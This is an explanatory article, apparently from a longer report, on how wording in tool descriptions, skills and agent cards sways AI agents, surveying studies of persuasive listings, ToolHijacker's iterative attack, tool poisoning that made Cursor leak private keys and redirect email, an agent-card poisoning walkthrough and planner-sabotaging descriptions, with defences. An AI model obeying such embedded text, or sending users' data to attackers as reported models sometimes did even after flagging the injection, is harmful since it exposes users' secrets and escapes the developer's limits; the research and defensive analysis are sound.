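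Faghih and colleagues then tested the edits on ten models. On average, the models used the tool with the assertive sentence in 81.8% of cases and the original in 7.3%. With the combined edits, the gap narrowed to 56.3% against 18.3%, so adding more claims can weaken the effect. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, was the most sensitive to the assertive sentence, using that tool in 87.2% of cases and the original in none. This is only one reasoning model, but the result suggests that more reasoning doesn't automatically protect a model from assertive wording.

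### The same test on skills and agent cards

In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), who also ran the ClawHub ranking experiment with appended strings, ran a paired test on the same 100 skills. They tested four versions of each skill's description, each with one added sentence that exaggerated the skill's abilities, told the agent to choose it, claimed it was actively maintained or claimed it was trustworthy. With five user requests per skill, this gave 2,000 trials for each of four models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B.

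The models chose the altered skill in 77.6% of trials on average. All four did so more than half the time, and Gemma and Qwen averaged above 80%. Exaggeration and direct requests worked best. The agents could also open a skill's full file before choosing, so they could have discovered that the two sets of instructions were the same.

The pairs weren't perfectly matched, however. In the examples that Saha and colleagues print, the altered skill also has "-pro" added to its name, and in their sample scenario it comes first in the list. A name alone can sway a model's choice. *AgentProv* (2026), a method for checking which model an online service is actually running, relies on this effect. It offers a model several tools with the same function, in random order and with closely matched descriptions. Different families of models favour different tools, apparently because of names in their training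 data. The 77.6% may therefore partly reflect the suffix, and perhaps the position.

Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, tested agent cards directly, though on a small scale and with old models. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini Pro 106 requests to book flights and a list of agents that included two versions of the same ticketing agent. In the first trial, they padded one version's name to three times its length without changing the meaning, and the models chose the version with the shorter name 96.7% of the time. In the second, they pasted one version's description three times in a row, and the models chose that version 89.6% of the time.

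The name result is the opposite of Zhang's on ClawHub, where shortening a long display name lowered a skill's search ranking. Zhang's long name contained words that people searched for, while Qiao and colleagues' padding probably added nothing useful. A provider may still face a trade-off, since extra words can help a listing reach the shortlist but then make the selector less likely to choose it.

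Tone had an even larger effect. The models chose a positive description over a negative one about 98% of the time, but few providers would publish a negative description of their own agent. In a more realistic trial with two descriptions of similar tone, the slightly more positive one still won 84% of the time. Qiao and colleagues don't describe swapping the order of the cards, so position may account for part of these results. Like the tool experiments, their trials indicate that wording sways the choice, but they are weak evidence of how much it matters in agent selection generally.

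### When praise beats a better tool

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) separated praise from information more carefully and also tested whether praise could make a model choose a tool that could not do the job. In the main study, two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, chose between two tools for each request. Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, presented each pair of tools in both orders, and used neutral filler to keep the descriptions equal in length. A script checked that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about what the tool could do.

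The praise consisted of superlatives, claims of popularity, expert endorsements and promises of happy users. Used together, these raised the share of trials in which the model chose the praised tool by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. On three kinds of task that Wang had held back until the analysis was final, the increase for nano was 35 points. Mini was tested on two of the three, and the increase was 31 points. These figures are provisional because independent raters had not yet confirmed that the phrases made no factual claims.

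Superlatives were the most effective single kind of persuasive wording, adding 31 points for nano and 39 for mini. Wang also tested a checkable specification, such as the grid resolution of a weather forecast, which did about as well as a superlative. A provider with a better tool therefore gained no more by stating a relevant fact than a rival did by calling its own tool excellent.

Wang then gave the praise to the weaker of two tools. If that tool covered the wrong region or language, neither model ever chose it, with or without praise. But if its numerical limit was too low for the task, praise raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. The table gives nano's results for each task, including two from the held-back set that aren't counted in the averages above.

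| What the task needs | Limit of the weaker tool | Limit of the capable tool | Weaker tool chosen, no praise | Weaker tool chosen, with praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB | 2 GB | 50% | 80% |
| Find 15 web sources | 5 results | 20 results | 8% | 68% |
| Run code for 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 30 minutes | 8% | 50% |
| Invite 40 people to a meeting | 5 people | 100 people | 5% | 35% |
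| Email 120 people | 3 people | 500 people | 0% | 20% |
| Analyse 250,000 rows of data | 1,000 rows | 10 million rows | 3% | 13% |

Nano did worst where it had to convert units or where the two limits were fairly close. Mini failed only on web search, where praise raised its rate of choosing the weaker tool from 0% to 43%. Wang split the results by type of limit only after seeing the data, and six tasks are too few to establish the cause. The praise also lengthened the weaker tool's description in this part of the study. Even so, the results suggest that praise does the most harm when the facts take some effort to compare. An orchestrator choosing between real agents will often face such comparisons, because a card seldom describes an agent's competence as simply as a list of supported languages would.

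A registry could make the comparison easier by showing limits in separate fields. When ordinary prose combined praise with a numeric limit, nano chose the capable tool 49% of the time. With the limits in fields and no sales text, it did so 88% of the time. Removing the praise accounted for most of this gain, since nano chose the capable tool 84% of the time when the prose had no praise. For mini, removing the praise helped, but the fields alone made no difference. Wang didn't test false entries, which a dishonest provider could write as easily as praise.

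Other fixes depended on the model. In an earlier exploratory study of five models, a "Sponsored" label reduced how often four of them chose the promoted tool by 26 to 34 percentage points, but had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3. A warning in the developer's instructions that some tools were commercial partners affected only Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 12 points. The label also does little against an attacker unless the registry can identify which listings need it.

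Even providers who aren't malicious have a strong reason to praise their tools. Wang estimates that praise multiplies the odds of nano choosing a tool by about 23. Suppose two equal tools split the traffic evenly. If one provider adds praise, its share rises to 23/24, or about 96%. If the other then does the same, both return to 50%, and if either later removes the praise, its share falls to 4%. In this simple model, praise gains a provider about 46 percentage points of traffic whether or not its competitor uses it, and writing a few sentences costs almost nothing. We should therefore expect registries to fill with sales language, which will make an attacker's boasts harder to notice.

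### One description for both stages

The attacks described so far assume that the model already sees the altered listing. ToolHijacker, an attack that Shi and colleagues developed, uses one description designed to win both retrieval and the final choice. The attacker chooses a task, such as weather forecasts, and tunes the description on a replica of the target system, using five sample requests.

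The description has two parts. The first part gets the tool onto the shortlist, so the attacker asks a language model to describe a tool that would answer all the sample requests. The second part persuades the selector, and the attacker finds it by trial and error:

1. An attacking model writes several variants of the persuasive text.
2. The replica's selector chooses a tool for every sample request, once with each variant in place.
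3. The attacker keeps the variants that won most often and shows the results to the attacking model, which writes new ones.
4. The search stops when one variant wins all five requests, or when it runs out of attempts.

Shi and colleagues also built a version that chooses individual words using the gradients of open models. The version that writes whole sentences is closer to what an ordinary provider could do, and it worked slightly better against most of the closed models.

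The tests of both versions covered eight models from 2023 and 2024, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a catalogue of 199 tools, the selectors chose the sentence-based version's tool for 83 to 99.7% of requests. In a catalogue of 9,650 tools, they chose it for 78 to 93%. Older attacks that wrote commands into the description succeeded on no more than 33% of requests against GPT-4o, partly because their text rarely reached the shortlist.

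To see what each part contributed, Shi and colleagues removed one at a time in a test on a single task with GPT-4o.

| Description | Reached the shortlist | Chosen overall | Chosen once shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Retrieval part only | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Persuasive part only | 65% | 63% | 97% |

The last column is the overall rate divided by the shortlist rate. A relevant description almost always got the tool onto the shortlist, but the selector seldom chose it because good rivals were also shortlisted. With persuasive text, the tool was chosen nearly every time it was shortlisted, but it missed the shortlist about a third of the time.

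The defences did poorly. StruQ trains a model to follow instructions only from the trusted part of its input, and SecAlign trains it to prefer answers that ignore injected commands. Under the sentence-based attack, the model still chose the attacker's tool for 93 to 99.7% of requests with StruQ and 90 to 97% with SecAlign. Both defences aim to stop a model from abandoning its task for another, but in this attack the model's task is still to choose a tool, and the attacker's description biases that choice.

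Known-answer detection places the suspect text after an instruction to repeat a certain phrase, and raises an alarm if the model fails to repeat it. It missed every malicious description, since none of them tried to draw the model away to a different task. Perplexity detection measures how surprising a text is to a language model, so it can catch garbled strings, but it missed all the sentence-based descriptions. A stricter version that examines a few words at a time caught one in the smaller catalogue and none in the larger. Shi and colleagues planted only seven malicious descriptions in each catalogue, so these rates are rough, but fluent text about the right subject contains little that such detectors can pick up.

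### Ten correct choices in a row

Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, consider an attacker who can observe the selector's choices and repeatedly revise the wording in response. Their method, LLMCert-T, gives a statistical upper bound on how often the selector chooses correctly against such an attacker.

In the standard set-up, a catalogue holds 300 tools from BFCL, the shortlist has ten places and the selector is Llama-3.1 8B. For each request, another language model invents five tools that sound suitable but do nothing, and the program adds labels such as "official" or a newer version number. The selector makes its choice. In the next round, the language model learns which tool won and replaces the five with more persuasive ones. A trial lasts up to ten rounds and counts as a success only if every choice was suitable:

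Z = J₁ × J₂ × … × J₁₀

Here J₁ is 1 if the first choice was suitable and 0 if it wasn't, and likewise for the other rounds. A single unsuitable choice therefore makes Z equal to 0.

The system succeeded in about 180 of 1,000 trials, from which Yeon and colleagues calculate a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.20. If the true success rate were above 20%, so few successes would occur less than 5% of the time. This certificate is strong evidence that the system fails often, although people usually expect a certificate to guarantee safety. It applies only to this kind of attacker, and a more skilled one could push the success rate lower.

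The selector could score 20% even if it chose well in most rounds, because the rule required it to choose well in all ten. For example, if it had an 85% chance of choosing well in each round and the rounds were independent, its probability of choosing well in all ten would be 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

The real rounds were not independent, though. The upper bound fell to 0.50 after one round, 0.30 after five and 0.20 after ten. If every round had carried an independent 50% chance of success, only about one trial in a thousand would have succeeded in all ten. Instead, some requests failed at once and others held up well. The decline between the fifth and tenth rounds corresponds to a success rate of about 92% per round. The first round is therefore the more useful warning, because a single batch of invented tools lowered the success rate to about 50%.

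The attacker did not cause all of those failures, since the selector chose well only 77% of the time even with no invented tools. Yeon and colleagues compare this figure, which comes from a single choice, with the ten-round result. But they ran the selector with some randomness, so it would probably have made further mistakes over ten rounds without invented tools too. A fairer comparison is the fall from 77% to about 50% in one round.

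The attack worked partly by keeping good tools off the shortlist. To remove this effect, Yeon and colleagues added a suitable tool whenever the shortlist lacked one. The ten-round bound rose from 0.20 to 0.43. In most trials, the selector still chose an invented tool at some point, even though the shortlist included a working one. A registry that guarantees a good option on every shortlist would help, but persuasive wording can still lead the model to choose a different tool.

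Yeon and colleagues tested five mitigations, first against the usual attacker and then against one who knew which mitigation was in use. Higher numbers mean the attacker can still succeed more often.

| Mitigation | Bound with the usual attacker | Bound when the attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | Not applicable |
| Retriever that removes near-duplicates | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Monitor for suspicious phrases | 0.26 | 0.21 |
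| StruQ | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| SecAlign | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.23 | 0.19 |

SecAlign did best, but it lost more than half of its gain once the attacker adapted. Sharing the decision among several agents gave mixed results. Groups of four had a bound of 0.27 in one popular framework and 0.08 in another.

A more lenient variant lets the selector try again after a failure, with a single batch of invented tools in place. The bound then rises from 0.50 to 0.57 with one retry, or to 0.63 if the system removes the failed tool first. With two retries and a report of what went wrong, it reaches 0.70. This variant is a better measure for harmless tasks, such as looking up the weather, but it doesn't suit tasks where the first mistake does the damage, because a retry can't recover passport details that an orchestrator has already sent to a malicious booking agent.

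The selectors in these tests were small open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model, appeared only in a test with invented tools whose descriptions the attacker had tuned against the smaller models. Its bounds ranged from 0.40 to 0.55, so the descriptions also worked on a model the attacker had not tuned them against, though less effectively.

### Results on newer models

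Wang's exploratory study gives the best direct comparison between older and newer models. It compared a sales-heavy description with a neutral one for the same tool. The sales-heavy version won about 95% of trials with DeepSeek-V3, 92% with o4-mini, a little over 80% with both GPT-5.4 models and 68% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. No single kind of praise had more than a slight effect on Claude, which was also the only one of the five models to choose the option in second position more often than the one in first.

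The gap persisted when the shortlist had five tools. DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini chose the sales-heavy tool in every trial, wherever it appeared in the list. Claude chose it 47% of the time, more than twice the 20% expected by chance. The effect of sales wording is probably smaller than these numbers, because Wang picked task areas where earlier runs had shown large effects, and the sales text also added length and hints about the tool's ability.

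*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) offers less direct evidence, from October. Its experiment added accurate notes to tool descriptions about each tool's access level and cost, then measured how often models chose a more powerful tool than the task required. The notes cut this rate by 19 percentage points for Qwen3.5-397B, by about 13 for DeepSeek-v3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and by 3 for GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose such a tool only 1.5% of the time without the notes, and adding them made no measurable difference.

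The notes were true and relevant, so the models were right to use them, and this isn't framing bias. But the result confirms that a few words in a description still change what these newer models choose. Developers can't remove this weakness by making models ignore descriptions, because a selector that couldn't respond to such words would be useless. They need models that give weight to relevant facts and little to praise, but a model reading only the description can't check whether a stated fact is true.

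None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026. The results so far don't support predicting that stronger models will resist persuasion, since o4-mini was swayed more easily than several weaker models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 much less easily than its contemporaries. An attacker also doesn't need to persuade every model. A public registry serves orchestrators built on many different models, and a boast that works on only some of them can still attract plenty of tasks.

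## When a description is read as an instruction

An agent's description can get the agent selected, but it can also contain instructions to the orchestrator's model that are unrelated to that choice, such as to send the user's details to a stranger's server.

An agent's description can cause an action even though no computer runs it as code. The orchestrator's software copies the description into the model's context, next to the user's request and a list of available tools. Any part of that context can change what the model writes next. If the description leads the model to write a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool.

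Older injection attacks exploit programs that fail to keep commands apart from data. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that skills don't separate the two at all. A skill's header enters the context as soon as someone installs the skill, while the main instructions enter only when the agent uses it. The header is therefore the more dangerous part, and a reviewer who studies the instructions may only skim it. Agent cards have separate fields, but these offer little protection once the orchestrator pastes their text into a single prompt.

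### Informing, persuading and commanding

A description informs when it gives the model a relevant fact, such as which airlines an agent can book. It persuades when it makes the agent more attractive without adding such a fact. It commands when it is written to determine what the model will do, regardless of the facts. Some commands concern only the choice of agent, but others can involve any tool the orchestrator has.

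Descriptions and instructions overlap. Suppose a listing says that its agent needs a file path. This is a fact about how to use the agent, but it also makes the model find a path and pass it on. If the provider rewrites it as "supply a file path", the sentence becomes grammatically a command, but nothing important changes. A model that ignored all such text couldn't use most tools.

A boast, however strong, leaves the decision to the model, so it is easier to classify than the agent card from emc2ai.io, one of the 310 that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues collected. QuickNode's public registry lists the agent as AgentEinstein, a service for cryptocurrency analysis and trading. According to the card, Einstein has 94.7% accuracy and "should be the top recommendation" when someone recommends crypto agents or blockchain analytics tools.

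Two annotators independently labelled this card malicious, and neither gave that label to any other card. The language models used as judges also labelled it malicious, but a set of fixed rules rated it only suspicious. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that the sentence contains no imperative verb. They classify the card as ranking manipulation, which they define as working without explicit instructions, but they also call the sentence a "directive".

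The provider's intent doesn't resolve the case, because an honest company and a thief could publish the same sentence, and the registry contains only the sentence. The provider may simply want customers, and nothing in the quoted text points to theft. Intent matters more when the registry's operators decide how to treat the provider afterwards.

Grammar is easy to check automatically, but a grammar check would wrongly flag "supply a file path" and miss the emc2ai card. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor that uses written rules to spot prompt injection, comes closer because it checks whether text draws the model away from what the user wanted. But its main rule looks for instructions that "explicitly direct" the model to do something extra, and a provider can avoid explicit direction.

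Users care about a description's effect on which agent is chosen. But that effect varies between models, and a registry has to judge a listing before it knows which models will read it. True and useful descriptions also affect the choice, so influence alone doesn't make a description an offence. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues didn't test whether the emc2ai sentence changes a real orchestrator's choice.

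A better test is whether the provider has the authority to decide the matter. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark, uses this test, allowing third-party text to supply information and guidance for the task but not to authorise a departure from what the user and the developer asked for.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) reach a similar position using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it is shared. Sending a passport number to the airline the user chose can be appropriate, but sending it to an unrelated address isn't, even if the card presents this as a technical requirement.

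| Text in a listing | Grammar | What it tries to change | Can the provider decide this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent needs a file path | Statement | The input the agent receives | Yes, for a file that belongs to the task |
| Supply a file path | Command | The input the agent receives | Yes, for a file that belongs to the task |
| This is the best flight agent | Statement | The choice of agent | It may describe its agent, but the claim is no evidence |
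| The agent should be the top recommendation | Statement | The choice of agent | No, ranking is the orchestrator's job |
| The tool fails unless it also receives a private key | Statement | What data leaves the user's machine | No |

The emc2ai card fails this test, although the likely harm is only a poor recommendation. A boast is hard to distinguish from a command when both concern only the choice of agent, but the difference is much clearer when a description includes instructions to take other actions.

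### Tool poisoning

The private-key example comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), which introduced the term "tool poisoning". Tool poisoning means hiding instructions in a tool's description, where the model reads them but the user usually doesn't.

Invariant tested the attack on Cursor, an AI coding assistant. The malicious tool added two numbers and also accepted a free-text note. According to its description, the tool would work only if the model first copied certain private files into the note. The description also included an instruction to hide this behind an explanation of the arithmetic. Cursor sent a private key for logging in to other machines and a configuration file of a kind that often holds passwords. It prompted the user to approve the call, but the approval window didn't show the full text that the tool would receive.

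In a second experiment, Invariant connected Cursor to a trusted email tool and a malicious tool for adding numbers. The malicious tool's description contained a claim that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a certain address. Cursor then sent the user's messages to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. Invariant calls this shadowing. It works even if the attacker's tool never runs. Similarly, a listed agent can interfere even if the orchestrator never chooses it.

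The software developer Simon Willison described the danger as a "confused deputy" problem, in which outsiders trick a program into misusing permissions it legitimately holds. The attacker didn't need to break into the email account, because Cursor already had access to it.

Invariant also warned that a provider can change a description after a user has approved it. It advised developers to show users the full description, block unapproved changes by checking its cryptographic fingerprint, and control how data moves between servers. Invariant develops security products for agents, and its post describes demonstrations but gives no success rates.

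Twenty common agent set-ups generally failed MCPTox, a benchmark of 1,348 malicious cases built on 353 real tools, according to the summary in *Weighing the Envelope* (2026). More capable models were often easier to exploit, presumably because they were better at following instructions of every kind.

That pattern no longer holds for every model. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (November 2026) ran poisoned tools in twelve frameworks, which are software kits for building agents. The attack succeeded in 22.9% of test cases overall, ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 8 of 530 cases and explicitly refused in 223, citing the poisoned description.

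In 64.9% of these successes, the evidence was that the model had issued the attacker's tool call, which doesn't prove that data was stolen. The researchers verified that a secret had leaked in 12.1% of the successes, or about 2.8% of all cases. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the text as a prompt injection and then sent the data anyway, so recognising an attack doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it. None of the twelve frameworks had a deliberate defence, so the user's safety depends largely on which model the developer chooses.

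Subtler wording produces a smaller difference between generations of models. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested tools that web pages offer to agents. Five of its attacks relied on how a description framed the malicious tool. On average, these attacks made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet call the tool in 39% of trials, compared with 30% for the newer GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For one of the five attacks, rates among the newer models ranged from 0% for Claude to 72% for Gemini.

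### A hotel booking that leaks

Agent cards carry the same risk as tool descriptions. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, lists poisoned descriptions as a threat to both and adds that the abilities and sample requests on a card can also carry an attack. In *One Agent to Rule Them All*, the security researcher Stav Cohen writes that A2A systems are vulnerable at the point where the orchestrator adds an outside card's text to its own instructions.

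Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* shows the sequence in a simulated hotel booking from March 2026. Keysight makes equipment and software for testing networks.

1. The orchestrator downloads and stores the cards of remote agents before any user makes a request. One card's description contains malicious instructions.
2. A user asks for a hotel and supplies a name, a city, dates and payment card details.
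3. The orchestrator builds a prompt from its own instructions, the request, every stored agent card and the tools it can use. It asks its model which agent should do the work and what steps to take.
4. The model follows the malicious text. Its plan begins by sending the whole booking to the attacker's server and then hands the task to the hotel agent as usual.
5. The orchestrator's software runs both steps.

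The orchestrator sends the data with its own web-request tool, so the attacker doesn't need to break into the orchestrator. Each step looks valid on its own because the software allows the model to use that tool. The normal booking follows, so the user may see nothing wrong.

The attack depends on several conditions, and a developer could remove any of them. The card's text reaches the model unaltered, in the same prompt as the payment details. The web-request tool can contact any address. Keysight describes no approval step and no check on the destination before the data is sent. The model also has to comply, and in the November measurements some models did so far more often than others. Keysight doesn't name its model or report how often the attack worked, and its post promotes a product that simulates the attack. The post is therefore evidence that the attack is possible, but not that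 it is common.

A malicious hotel agent that is chosen for the booking would receive much of this data anyway. The extra request matters most when the orchestrator would have withheld something from that agent, such as the payment card number, or when the task goes to another agent. Keysight's orchestrator puts every stored agent card into the prompt, so in principle the malicious text could come from an agent unrelated to hotels.

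### Why marking text as data helps only partly

The simplest defence is to put markers around each description and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. A related technique, sandwich prevention, repeats the real task after the outside text. Shi and colleagues built this into the selection prompt they attacked, and the model still chose their malicious tool most of the time.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers an explanation. Developers use special tags to mark whether text comes from the user, the developer or a tool. The researchers placed identical web text inside different tags and used the model's internal activity to build a probe that identifies which role the model assigns to a passage. They found that the role also depends on the text's style and position. Text that sounds like a user can therefore gain some of a user's influence even when the tags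 mark it as data.

Training can strengthen the separation. *StruQ* (2024) introduced a defence of the same name and tested it against an automated attack that keeps revising its injected text. The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 9% on a Llama model and from 100% to 36% on a Mistral model. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) retested StruQ and a similar defence, SecAlign, and found that existing attacks still worked to some degree, attacks adapted to the defences worked better, and both defences made the models somewhat less useful.

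Clear limits in the developer's or user's instructions also help. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave email assistants messages that combined an authorised request with an unauthorised one to contact an outsider. The test involved no attacker. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, but in only 12% when its instructions required approval for external messages. The same instruction eliminated the error in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

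Agent selection is harder to protect because the selector can't ignore the descriptions. The developer wants a description to affect only the choice of agent and how the orchestrator calls it. The developer can state this limit in an ordinary prompt, but the prompt can't enforce it, because the same model reads the descriptions and plans the actions.

Even a model that kept to the rule would face claims it couldn't check. Suppose a flight agent's card says that the airline needs a passport number before it will quote a fare. For some routes this might be true, and a thief could write the same sentence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base an impossibility argument on such pairs. If the model has exactly the same information in both cases, it must send the number with the same probability, p, in both:

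P(obeys the thief) + P(blocks the honest request) = p + (1 − p) = 1

Making the orchestrator more cautious lowers the first probability only by raising the second. The proof doesn't show that such pairs always exist, and an orchestrator that could verify the claim could tell them apart, for example by looking up the airline's requirements in a reliable source.

Some of their experiments suggest that training against injection can make this kind of judgement worse. They asked a model only to summarise emails, so it should not have replied to any, but some of the emails invited the assistant to send a reply. The ordinary Llama-3.3-70B model replied in 50 to 54% of cases, and a version trained with SecAlign replied in 85 to 88%. The emails contained no telltale phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, so there was little for the trained model to detect.

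Letting the attacker revise the emails raised the success rate against a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 0.67% to 96.7%, often because the attacker forged an earlier message in which the user gave permission. The final emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases without further changes. A provider in a registry has a harder task than Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacker, who knew the target's instructions and could try up to 45 emails per scenario. The provider has to write one text for its card before the user makes a request.

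### Limiting what the orchestrator can do

The strongest reply is that a developer can block such attacks even if the model can be fooled. If the orchestrator has no tool that can send data to arbitrary addresses, the text in Keysight's card can't make it send data to one.

Permissions alone don't protect the choice of agent, though. An earlier system, IsolateGPT, ran each app in its own isolated environment but let its planner read and trust every app's description. In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) attacked IsolateGPT with two invented taxi apps, QuickRide and MetroHail. QuickRide's description included an instruction to leave out MetroHail, and the user saw only QuickRide's fare.

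ACE makes the plan before any app's description can influence it. A model reads only the user's request and writes a short program with placeholders, such as one for "load a document" and another for "summarise text". A second model then compares the placeholders with the installed apps one pair at a time, so that one app's description can't bias the model against another app. Where several apps fit, ACE prefers the plan that needs the fewest permissions. It also checks which data would reach which app and rejects a plan that sends financial data to an app without clearance for it. Each app then runs in isolation, and no model reads its output.

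This design would block the extra step in Keysight's attack, since a card can't add a step to a finished plan. In 1,054 tests in which apps returned malicious output, ACE never ran an app that the attacker wanted it to run. Those tests didn't involve malicious descriptions, however. Li and colleagues report only one attack that used a malicious description, the QuickRide attack, which also failed.

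ACE's security made it less useful. With the best pair of models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, ACE completed 75.2% of tasks. It found the right app 82.1% of the time, and 91.7% of those apps then ran correctly. Newer models would probably do better, but the design itself rules out some useful work. People often use an agent because they need its report to decide what to do next, and an orchestrator whose model can't read the report can't use it that way.

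The choice of agent also remains open to deception. ACE still uses descriptions to match apps to placeholders, so a provider can claim an ability that its app lacks. The preference for fewer permissions may even help an attacker, because developers declare which permissions their apps need. An attacker's remote agent can request few permissions on the user's machine and do its damage elsewhere.

Permissions also can't control what an agent does with data it needs. ACE can stop a traveller's passport number from going to an unrelated server if the user has labelled it correctly, but it can't stop the chosen flight agent from selling the number.

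Human approval covers some of the remaining risk. Unit 42 recommends that the software pause before any sensitive action and ask the user through a separate channel that the model can't influence. The request should show exactly what will be sent and where, which Cursor's approval window failed to do. Li and colleagues warn that users tire of repeated requests, so a developer has to reserve them for important actions. Users are much more likely to catch a strange destination than a dishonest agent, because someone who asked for a flight has little reason to refuse the flight agent's request for a passport number.

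## How one listed agent's description can alter the whole plan

An orchestrator that never sends data to unfamiliar agents can still make a bad plan, because its planner usually reads the descriptions of all the agents it could use before assigning any work. Text in one description can change how the planner divides the task, which agents it picks and what it tells them to do, even if it never picks the agent described.

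Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage one listed agent's description can do to a plan in *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes*. Researchers had already seen part of this effect with tools. Invariant Labs' shadowing attack worked without the malicious tool running. *MCP-ITP* (2026) automated a similar attack. According to *SEAL* (2026), that attack makes an agent call harmless tools without calling the poisoned one.

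Those attacks aim at a particular forbidden action, such as redirecting an email, whereas Yu and colleagues' descriptions only make the plan worse. The user's goal stays the same, and the agents are honest and do what the planner asks. Permission limits could stop the theft in Keysight's hotel booking, but they have nothing to block here because no step needs a permission that the orchestrator lacks.

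### What a plan contains

Yu and colleagues write planning as a function:

π = p(x, D)

Here x is the user's request, D is the set of descriptions that the planner reads, p is the planner and π is the plan. Since the planner reads D as a whole, changing one description can change any part of π. They break the plan into four parts:

π = (S, E, g, U)

S is the set of subtasks, and E is the set of dependencies, which specify which subtasks must wait for which others. The function g assigns each subtask to an agent, and U contains the specifications, or instructions, for each subtask. A real planner needn't produce these parts separately.

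One of their example questions is how many more encoder layers BERT base, a language model from 2018, has than the original Transformer from 2017. The answer is 6, since BERT base has 12 and the Transformer has 6. The table compares the planner's normal plan with the one it wrote after they altered one agent's description.

| Part of the plan | Honest descriptions | One altered description |
|---|---|---|
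| Subtasks (S) | Three: look up each number, then subtract | Seven: look up each number, confirm each elsewhere, reconcile the sources, subtract, check the subtraction |
| Dependencies (E) | The subtraction waits for both look-ups | The longest chain has five steps |
| Assignments (g) | Web agent twice, reasoning agent once | Web agent four times, reasoning agent twice, Python agent once |
| Specifications (U) | Extract each number from reliable sources | Also cite the source and weigh the sources' credibility |

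The altered description belonged to a database agent that appears in neither plan. Each extra step also sounds careful and would be sensible for some questions. A person reviewing the second plan might find it fussy but would have little reason to suspect an attack.

### Eight strategies and their results

Yu and colleagues tested eight strategies in three classes. Three of the strategies change the structure of the plan. The provider can describe handovers between agents as risky, so that the planner merges steps that should stay separate. The provider can also describe small steps as safer, so that the planner splits the work too finely, or describe repeated checking as essential, so that the planner adds needless checks.

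An attacker can use an agent's description to change the planner's assignments in two ways. The description can make an agent sound so capable that the planner gives it work it is unsuited to, or so unreliable that the planner avoids it. That agent can belong to someone other than the attacker.

The other three change the specifications. The planner may require exhaustive work, such as following every link on every page. It may no longer request results that later steps need, such as the location of a saved file. Or it may present a guess about the answer as fact before any agent has looked for evidence.

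The test system, built on Microsoft's AutoGen framework, had a planner and seven agents, one each for databases, the web, documents, media, Python code, the command line and reasoning. All of them ran on DeepSeek-V3.2. Yu and colleagues added text only to the database agent's description and left its account of what the agent does intact. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions that often require web pages, documents, images or audio. Another model, Qwen3-Max, judged most features of the plans.

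| Strategy | Change in the plans | Questions solved | Tokens per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.3% | 1.52 million | 902 s |
| Split too finely | Subtasks per question: 2.0 to 6.3 | 68.6% | 1.56 million | 1,912 s |
| Merge too much | Subtasks per question: 2.0 to 1.0 | 72.5% | 1.03 million | 638 s |
| Add needless checks | Subtasks that only check others: 5% to 49% | 56.9% | 3.22 million | 1,769 s |
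| Overuse an agent | Plans using the command-line agent: 2% to 13% | 72.5% | 1.51 million | 862 s |
| Exclude an agent | Plans using the web agent: 60% to 4% | 37.3% | 0.19 million | 521 s |
| Demand excessive work | Subtasks with excessive demands: 40% to 54% | 66.7% | 2.04 million | 1,252 s |
| Withhold results | Needed results not requested: 20% to 56% | 72.5% | 1.45 million | 887 s |
| Settle on a guess | Subtasks that fix one reading too early: 10% to 19% | 74.5% | 1.29 million | 885 s |

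Excluding the web agent did the most harm, cutting the success rate from 84.31% to 37.25%. The system skipped research it needed to do, which also cut token use by 87%, so an operator who watched only costs would have seen an improvement.

Some of the paper's summaries of execution time and token use disagree with its tables. Its list of contributions states that execution time more than tripled, but the largest increase in the tables is from 902 to 1,912 seconds (112%), which is slightly more than double. The paper also gives the rise in tokens from needless checks as 11.93% in one place, but the table's figures work out to 111.93%, which matches the abstract.

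Splitting tasks too finely doubled the time taken but added only 3% to token use. In the example plan, the longest chain of dependent steps grew from two to five, which may explain the extra time, because agents can't work in parallel when each has to wait for the one before.

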